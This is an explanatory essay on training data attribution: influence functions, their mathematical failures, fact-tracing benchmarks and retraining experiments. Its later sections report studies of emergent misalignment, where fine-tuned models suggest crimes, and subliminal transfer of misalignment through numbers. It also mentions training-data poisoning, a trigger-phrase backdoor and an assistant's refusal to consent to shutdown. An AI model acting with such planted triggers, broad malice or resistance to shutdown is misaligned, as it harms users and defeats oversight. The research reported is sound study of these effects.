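Each estimate is two-thirds of the true change, so the estimates still rank the examples correctly. The gap comes entirely from the dropped term. With that term included, the shift is $4\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which is exactly $-2$ at $\epsilon = -1/3$. Removing the 9 also reduces the resistance to moving the prediction, because only two examples remain. In this model the true change is always $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so with a million examples the two would differ by one part in a million.

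Using the shift to estimate the change in a query's loss requires another linear approximation. Suppose the correct answer to the query is 3. The loss and its gradient both start at 2, so the estimated change in loss from removing 9 is $2 \times (-1.33) = -2.67$. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error; the true loss falls to 0.

### Influence without resemblance

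Koh and Liang found influential training examples that nobody would have picked by looking at them. One of the training images that helped a network recognize a fish was a picture of a dog. In a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, many training images of sevens made the model less confident that a given test image was a seven. Ranking the training images by pixel similarity to the test image missed all of these.

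Koh and Liang also used influence scores to alter training images too slightly for people to notice. They attacked each of 591 test images separately, and for 335 of them, altering one of the 1,800 training images and retraining the network's top layer was enough to flip the prediction. The altered image looks the same as the original and supports the same conclusions, yet swapping one for the other can change the network's prediction.

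To check the influence-function formula, Koh and Liang removed training images one at a time and retrained a simple digit classifier without each one. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, but in that test they continued training from the network's existing parameters after removing each image, rather than retraining from scratch.

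### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached an exact minimum, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. The last assumption means that the Hessian is positive definite and therefore has an inverse. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. For example, suppose the model above stored its prediction as the sum of two parameters, $a + b$. Then 1 and 4 would do as well as 2 and 3, and the Hessian would be a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has no inverse. Large networks have vast numbers of these flat directions, in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss, and developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

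In practice, researchers replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small number $\lambda$, called damping, along its diagonal. The resulting matrix $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. In the two-parameter example, the estimated shift becomes $8\epsilon/(2+\lambda)$, which approaches the earlier $4\epsilon$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

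These repairs produce a number, but it is not obvious what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared it with leave-one-out retraining, which trains a new model without the example, and split the discrepancy into five parts. The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining begins from the original starting parameters, while the formula begins from the finished ones. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which penalizes moving far from the finished parameters. The *non-convergence gap* arises because training had not finished, so further training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example. The other two are *linearization error*, from the linear approximation, and *solver error*, from computing the inverse approximately. The three gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy, and more accurate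 computation would not close them, because they arise from the formula and retraining answering different questions.

The small model shows why non-convergence matters. Suppose someone stops training when the prediction is 4. Training to the end without the 9 gives 3, a change of $-1$. But finishing training with all three examples would have raised the prediction by 1, to 5, so removing the 9 accounts for a change of $-2$.

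Bae and colleagues found that the practical formula closely tracks something they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. Starting from the finished parameters $\theta^s$, it looks for the parameters that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they are now. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction is from the old one. When the loss is half the squared error, it is half the squared distance between them. The middle term rewards fitting $z$ worse, and $\epsilon$ is the weight taken away from $z$. The last term keeps the parameters close to their current values. Together, the three terms describe a finished model partly unlearning one example while changing as little else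 as possible.

Bae and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits. They deleted 20 random training examples from each network, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
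| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the exact values in the two retraining columns don't mean much, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate about a different question, rather than "fragile", as earlier researchers had called them. They also argue that this is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. That seems right, since someone cleaning up a dataset only needs a list of examples to inspect. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer if it had never seen a particular page.

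### Reaching large language models

A network with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 sextillion entries, far too many to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an approximation called EK-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million parameters, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates it from two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. It then measures the curvature along the directions those two matrices define. Inverting the small matrices takes little compute and is needed only once per model. The approximation treats the layers as independent, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most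 of a language model's parameters.

They checked the results against the proximal Bregman response because retraining would have taken too much compute. They acknowledge that they did not test how well it captures the effects of training that people care about.

The other computational burden was the training data. Scoring a passage requires its gradient, and computing gradients for the entire training set takes as much computation as training the model did, for every new query. One solution was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the query, counting rare words more heavily. In those experiments, a passage with little wording in common with the query could not be identified as a cause, however much it had shaped the answer. A Korean page giving the moon's diameter in miles would probably have been filtered out, while a page about a 3,475-kilometer road would have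 had a good chance of staying in.

Grosse and colleagues recognized that this biased the results and could hide the most interesting cases. So they also developed a way to process many queries at once, which let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages, still only a fraction of the training data. Relevance also affected which passages they showed. When nearly all of a passage's influence came from a few tokens, the passage often looked irrelevant to the query, so they marked it as spurious and generally showed the next one instead. They left open whether such passages reflected errors in the method or real influence. This rule might discard a cause like the road page, which affects the answer only through one string.

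Their best-known finding is that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The word-overlap filter can't easily explain this trend, since it favors shared wording for models of every size. The assistant that gave the refusal was a different, larger model with further training, so the scores are evidence about how a model could come to produce such a reply, not about why this assistant produced it.

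Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell to nearly zero when a passage put the answer before the subject of the question. "The moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers" and "3,475 kilometers is the diameter of the moon" support the answer equally well, but this finding suggests that only the first would do much to produce it. An influence score of 1 here means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For eight queries they examined closely, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10%, so the answers seem to have come from many passages together.

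### The three choices behind a score

The mismatch that Bae and colleagues found is part of a more general problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has no meaning until someone specifies three things:

- the *behavior* $B$, a number measured on the model, such as its loss on the query
- the *intervention* $P$, such as removing a training example or giving it more weight
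- the *training process* $T$ that turns the intervention into a new model, such as full retraining or a single update

The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then the average difference in the behavior between the new model and the original one:

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{new}}) - B(q;\theta)\right]$$

Two methods can disagree because one estimates this quantity badly, which Li and colleagues call approximation error, or because they estimate different quantities, which is specification mismatch. Most researchers had blamed approximation error.

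To separate the two, Li and colleagues used a simple clothing-image classifier with a single optimum, so they could compute most of the quantities almost exactly. They repeated the tests with a small neural network trained on photographs. Each time, they changed one of the three choices and scored how closely the resulting rankings of the training examples agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

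| Choice changed | Comparison | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss or margin over the best wrong class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behavior | Loss or raw score of the correct class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal or extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Process | One update or five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Process | One update or re-optimization by the inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 0.06 |

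Using five updates instead of one barely changed the ranking. But the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which influence functions use, was almost unrelated to the ranking from a single update. Many methods that need less compute estimate the effect of a single update by multiplying the two gradients without the Hessian.

The order can reverse even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the average loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (2, 0), and example B's is (0, 1). A single small update on A lowers the query loss twice as much as one on B. After re-optimization, the relative sizes of the effects are $2/10 = 0.2$ for A and $1/0.1 = 10$ for B, because fitting the rest of the data undoes most of A's effect but little of B's. Both rankings are correct, since the first measures the effect of a single update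 and the second measures the effect after re-optimization.

The two methods' lists of the most influential examples partly matched. Their top 5% overlapped by 38% for clothing and 28% for photographs, compared with about 5% by chance. The near-zero correlations therefore understate how useful the rankings are to someone who looks only at the top examples.

The choice of behavior also mattered in language models. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 science questions with explanations. A tenth of the examples had wrong answers, and another tenth had explanations copied from unrelated questions. They scored how highly each method ranked the bad examples, with 1 meaning that all of them came first and about 0.1 meaning random order. When the behavior was the model's score for the answer, or its margin over the other choices, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94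 at finding wrong answers. When the behavior was the loss on the explanation, they scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The mismatched explanations, however, were easier to find using the loss on the explanation.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Other examples had the same phrase in a different context and a correct answer. Ranking examples by their similarity to the query inside the model flagged 21% of these harmless lookalikes, twice the rate of random selection. TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients from several points in training, flagged 0.1% when it measured influence on the model's score for the answer. Removing the 10% of the data that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success from 81% to about 5%, nearly the same as removing only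 the planted examples. This retraining result is much stronger evidence of cause than a ranking alone.

The standard influence score for a language model estimates how a tiny change in the weight of one training passage would change the log-probability of one exact answer. It assumes that the finished model readjusts only locally, with its other predictions held nearly fixed. A high score means that the finished model is sensitive to that passage. It doesn't follow that a model trained without the passage would have answered differently, let alone that the passage supports the answer. A passage with a low score can also have mattered early in training, when the model's parameters were very different.

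### Following the training run

Newer methods analyze the training the model actually went through instead of a local readjustment. *Unrolled differentiation* goes back through the training updates and calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered each update and, through it, all the later ones. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that this does not require training to have reached a minimum.

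The model that predicts a mean shows the difference. If it starts at 0 and takes one update of half the gradient, its prediction moves to 2.5, and the data point 9 contributes exactly 1.5 of that. Differentiating through the update gives 1.5, while the original influence formula, applied at 2.5, gives 2.17.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made this practical for larger networks. A metagradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to choices made before training, and according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing one takes about as much computation as training the model. Earlier methods predicted how a new model would behave on average if someone trained it on different data, whereas MAGIC predicts how this particular model would have turned out with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. When Ilyas and Engstrom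 removed random 1% subsets from the data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from the examples' original weights, so it works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that small changes in these weights have proportionate effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers have to modify them before using MAGIC.

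Long training runs are a bigger obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they worked back through a full run of 30,518 updates, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update, until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth produced usable numbers, but the resulting predictions had correlations of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining, barely better than chance. Over stretches of 100 updates in a somewhat larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. The method can therefore show which examples mattered during a short stretch of training, but in this test it could not do so for the whole run.

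Training is partly random, so a result about one run may also not hold for the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and tries to predict how changing the data would shift that distribution. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary influence functions approximate this shift, which gives them a justification that does not depend on reproducing a particular run.

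Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole categories of data were consistent across runs. For example, worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. This is good evidence that worked examples taught the model this kind of arithmetic, but a claim that one particular block did so may be true of one model and false of another trained on the same text.

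## Training documents that state a fact and those that taught it

Facts are convenient for comparing support with cause because anyone can read a training document and see whether it states a fact that a model has produced. Finding out whether the document taught the model that fact is much harder. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called this task *fact tracing* in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. They wanted to find the training examples that had caused a model to state a particular fact, but they graded the results by whether the examples stated that fact, and later researchers did the same.

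### How researchers grade fact tracing

The benchmark contains sentences from Wikipedia, each labeled with the facts it expresses. A method starts from a fact that the model gets right, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and ranks the training sentences by how much they contributed. It should rank the "true proponents", the sentences whose labels include that fact, first.

The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each fact, it takes 1 divided by the position of the first true proponent in the ranking, and it averages these values over all the facts. Suppose a method produces these rankings:

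| Fact | Position of the first sentence that states it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The diameter of the moon | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Poland | 4 | 0.25 |
| The birthplace of Barack Obama | 2 | 0.5 |

The mean is 1.75/3, or about 0.58. But the three sentences ranked above the first statement of Poland's capital may be the ones that taught the model the answer, for instance because they say that the Polish parliament meets in Warsaw. If so, the method has ranked the causes correctly but scores only 0.25. A program that ignored the model and searched for statements of the fact would get a perfect score. The score therefore measures how well a method finds support.

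BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model, so it ranks the texts the same way whichever model gave the answer. On the benchmark, BM25 scored 0.78, while the best method that did use the model scored 0.68.

Akyürek and colleagues argued for treating the sentences that state a fact as the ones that taught it to the model. They trained a model further on the benchmark's sentences and kept only the facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterward. The model presumably learned those facts from the new sentences, but they acknowledged that it may not have learned each fact from the sentences that state it. For example, a model could infer that Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, and the labels would usually miss that sentence.

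They also built an artificial benchmark to rule out such inferences. Its facts connect made-up entities at random, so no fact can be inferred from another, and each entity has four different names, which makes word matching harder. The gradient method TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. These scores are upper limits because they come from shortlists that always included the true proponents. Still, the causal method did very well when only a statement of a fact could have taught the model that fact.

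Word matching isn't fully reliable at finding support either. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query is a claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million people a month. BM25's second result is a sentence that gives the figure as over 95 million. It shares nearly all the important words with the claim but contradicts it.

Retraining can show whether the true proponents taught the model the facts they state. *TRAK* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the benchmark's texts, then repeated the training with different texts removed. They measured how far accuracy fell on 50 questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

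| Texts removed before retraining | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those that TRAK, a gradient-based method, ranked highest | 34% |
| Those that BM25 ranked highest | 10% |
| Those with labels saying that they state the facts | 12% |

TRAK scored 0.42 on the benchmark, against 0.77 for BM25. But removing the training documents TRAK chose hurt the model's performance almost three times as much as removing the ones the benchmark labeled correct.

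Some labels may be wrong, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models may also combine facts. A model can infer which country has the largest pyramid from "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", but neither sentence counts as a true proponent. Or a model may learn a pattern, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it to call a person from Korea Korean. Unlike the two Giza sentences taken together, the Bulgaria sentence helps to produce an answer that it doesn't support.

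### Support and influence in pretraining

Those experiments used fine-tuning, a short stage of extra training. Models learn most of their facts earlier, in pretraining, which is longer and uses far more text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced the model's facts through the whole collection.

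Their method, TrackStar, belongs to the same family as influence functions. It compresses the gradient of every passage to about 65,000 numbers, applies an approximate correction for curvature, and rescales each result to the same length. Without the rescaling, long, irrelevant passages would fill the top of the ranking because they tend to have large gradients. A passage's score is the similarity between its compressed gradient and the query's. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but with them TrackStar can score every passage, whereas Grosse and colleagues had to filter by shared words first for most of their searches.

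Chang and colleagues graded each method on support, using the mean reciprocal rank, and on influence, using a test they call *tail-patching*. In this test, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. A method's tail-patching score is the average change over the ten passages it ranks highest.

They ran both tests on 5,415 facts, first with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then with all of C4. On average, only about 2.5 of the Wikipedia sentences state each fact. C4 has no labels, so a second model judged which passages entail the fact. A check by hand found errors in 11 to 13% of its judgments.

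| How the texts were chosen | Wikipedia: retrieval score | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: retrieval score | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels saying that they state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found did more than twice as much as BM25's to make the model produce it. Even sentences labeled as stating the fact had little more than half the effect of TrackStar's texts.

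TRAK did very well in the retraining experiment but failed here. In a replication with about 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 for retrieval. With all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001, and the sentences it selected slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. A method that finds causes in a small collection may find nothing useful in a large one.

Tail-patching is itself a proxy for what happened in training. It adds a training step at the end, when the model may have learned the fact long before. Another step on a sentence that taught the model the fact early on would then have little effect, so that sentence would score low. The test also resembles TrackStar, whose score modifies the product of gradients that estimates the effect of a single update.

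The resemblance doesn't guarantee TrackStar a good result. When Chang and colleagues ranked the C4 passages without the rescaling and the curvature correction, the top passages raised the probability by only 0.04%. But in the classifiers that Li and colleagues studied, ranking texts by the effect of one update gave almost unrelated results to ranking them by the effect of full re-optimization. The tail-patch results show which texts would change the finished model, but they are weaker evidence about which texts taught it.

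### Influential text that doesn't state the fact

For moderately common facts, whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages entailed the fact. Another 40% mentioned at least part of one entity's name.

The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked information about Shumye and predicted the city from the association between his first name and Ethiopia. If they are right, the passage helped cause the correct answer but is almost no evidence for it.

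Other passages in the real training set seem to make an answer more likely whatever the question, like the road page in the moon example. The model wrongly identified "Présent" as an English word, and one of the top passages for that answer was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. The page doesn't mention "Présent", but it could have taught the model to guess "English" when asked about a language.

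Some passages partly support the fact. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a fair reason to guess Dutch. Others are probably noise, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics.

TrackStar's retrieval score rose with model size and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. That interpretation fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that the most influential passages for small models often share little more than a few strings with the query. But the score would also rise if gradients measured influence better in larger models, and these results can't separate the two explanations. The gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

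### Removing what states the fact

When an influence method highly ranks text that doesn't entail a fact, the method may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact from that text. To find out which, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and identified what the first model had learned that the second had not. They then checked whether influence methods, applied to the first model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

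Some of the properties were grammatical, such as the pattern in "There are few cars". The others were facts, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one, but kept them if that entity appeared 30,000 times or more, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would distort the whole collection. They did this for models trained on about 5 billion tokens, one on Wikipedia and one on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

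Removing all this evidence had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. On facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the other. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%, but it must have got roughly 160 others right that the original had missed. Some of these gains come from the multiple-choice format. A model trained on no text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it by mistake as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to choose Prague. With only one training run per condition, some of the losses and gains are probably also due to chance.

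Sindlinger and colleagues tested the influence methods only on the facts that the retrained model had lost. They measured *precision at 10*, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property in question. For facts, the best method reached 35% with Common Corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. When a method called K-FAC ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

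Some evidence suggests that the estimates are poor. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to gradient rescaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. But when the property was a construction like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had it, so the same methods can find a property when particular sentences contain it.

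The scoring may also underrate the methods. A sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities, but the retraining had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one. Losing those sentences may be part of why the second model didn't know the fact, so an influence method could have been right to rank them highly and still have lost points.

Other retraining experiments give more direct evidence that models learn facts from text that doesn't state them in one sentence. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained an English-trained model on Persian text, then asked it about 500 facts in Persian. Each question had five possible answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart.

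| Persian training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| With a similar amount of other text removed instead | 47.2% |
| None | 26.0% |

Removing the sentences that could state the fact accounts for a little under half of the drop from 46.6% to 32.4%. Removing sentences that mention the subject without the answer accounts for the rest. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model connects neighboring sentences. For example, "Einstein spent his last years at the Institute for Advanced Study. He died in Princeton" states where Einstein died, but neither sentence contains both names. Some of what looks like indirect evidence may therefore be ordinary support split across two sentences.

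Repeating a subject's name without saying anything about the subject didn't help. When Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained only the name, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, although the repetitiveness of the replacements may have caused part of that drop.

The opposite mistake is to count a sentence that mentions both entities but doesn't state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts any sentence that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing as an occurrence of the fact that Boeing makes the plane. "A Boeing executive flew home on a 747" would count, though it doesn't say who makes the plane. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents that mention both entities, then repeated part of a model's pretraining. They concluded that neither joint mentions nor standard search methods fully explain what the model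 learned.

Indirect evidence clearly matters, but this doesn't show that influence methods identify the right indirect evidence. To test that, researchers could retrain the model twice, once without the single-entity sentences that a method ranks highest and once without an equal number of other sentences about the same entity. If the model lost the fact only in the first case, the high scores would be correct. The TRAK experiment was a similar test of fine-tuning on a small scale, but nobody has done one for the pretraining of a large model.

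### Facts and procedures

When a language model does a calculation, the training texts that seem to influence it most usually don't contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used influence functions to rank 5 million pieces of pretraining text for 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems. They then searched the 500 most influential pieces for each question's answer.

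| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Math problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the collection and found that it did contain intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, in texts that had not made the top 500. For the problem (7 − 4) × 7, a text containing "7 − 4 = 3" supports the first step of the solution, but such texts had no special influence on the model.

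Texts that show how to do the calculation did rank among the most influential. Formulas or code for computing the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A text that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas a text's influence on one factual question usually didn't predict its influence on another. This correlation between problems was mostly absent for control questions that looked like the math problems but required no calculation, so similar wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

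A JavaScript function for computing slopes supports the answer that a particular line has a slope of 6 only in combination with the numbers in the question. An evaluator that compares each training text with the answer alone will reject the function and accept a worksheet that happens to include the same line. But someone who wants to know why the model can solve these problems would learn more from the function.

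The 5 million pieces contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues admit that the models might have relied on rare texts outside this sample, though they think this is unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. They didn't retrain either model without the slope code, but they checked their method in a fine-tuning experiment. Removing the examples it ranked as most influential hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

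### Word-for-word matches

OLMoTrace, which searches a model's full training data for exact matches, can help users find both documents that support an answer and documents that caused it, if they treat the matches as leads. It finds the longest passages of the answer that also appear in the training data, then keeps those with the least common words. An answer of typical length yields about 23 such passages. OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

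In one example, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in its training data. The user can then open the document and follow the link to the original web page. The page may support the claim, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match isn't in itself supporting evidence, so the user still has to check what the page says and who wrote it before deciding whether to trust it.

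Keeping only unusual phrases also makes the matches better clues about causes, since a common phrase could have come from many sources, but they are still only clues. In another example, a model solves a competition problem and correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line of calculation appears word for word in the training data, and the model may have memorized it. But Ruis and colleagues found that texts containing the steps of a calculation were rarely influential, so the match is weak evidence that this document taught the model to do the calculation.

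In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth measured how closely attribution by word matching agrees with attribution by gradients. They applied 12 attribution methods to 35 fine-tuned models. For each pair of methods, they took two training documents at random and tried to predict from one method's scores which document the other method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type, such as two that use gradients. It never exceeded 65% between word matching and gradients.

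Reading the documents that each method treated as similar showed that BM25 often matched instructions and templates that recur throughout the training data. Gradient methods grouped documents by what the model had to do. For example, they put refusals of unsafe requests close to replies about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth's results show that one type of method is a poor substitute for the other. This is a problem for the common shortcut of using word matching to draw up a shortlist and gradients to rank it, as Grosse and colleagues did. The results don't show which type identifies causes correctly, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the documents.

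## Training examples that look harmful and those that cause harmful behavior

When a model misbehaves, developers often search its training data for examples that resemble the misbehavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe a case where that search could easily miss the cause. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to get money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

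In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Someone who read only the code therefore could not have predicted its effect on the model.

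Wang and colleagues found the same effect in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each field they had GPT-4o write correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd or satirical replies, because training on obviously wrong answers produced more of those. Still, a reviewer who removed only the obvious errors would leave in plenty of data that causes misalignment.

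Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens that character and makes the other things it would say more likely too. They support this with a direction they found in GPT-4o's activations that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. If this explanation is right, the bad car advice does resemble the suggestion to rob a bank, despite the different topic, because a malicious adviser might give both.

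Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also found that topic is a poor guide to which training examples cause harmful behavior. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic, so bad tutoring about finance may come from examples of bad tutoring about medicine.

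### Numbers that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the behavior it causes. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that these students chose owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

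A theoretical argument by Cloud and colleagues explains why the content may not matter if teacher and student start from the same model. A simple version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$, and let the matrix $J$ record how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each parameter. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

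$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the inputs, so learning to match the teacher's numbers cannot move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. The argument doesn't establish how much of a particular trait will transfer. Strictly, it also applies only to teachers whose parameters have changed, not to those that were just given a prompt about owls.

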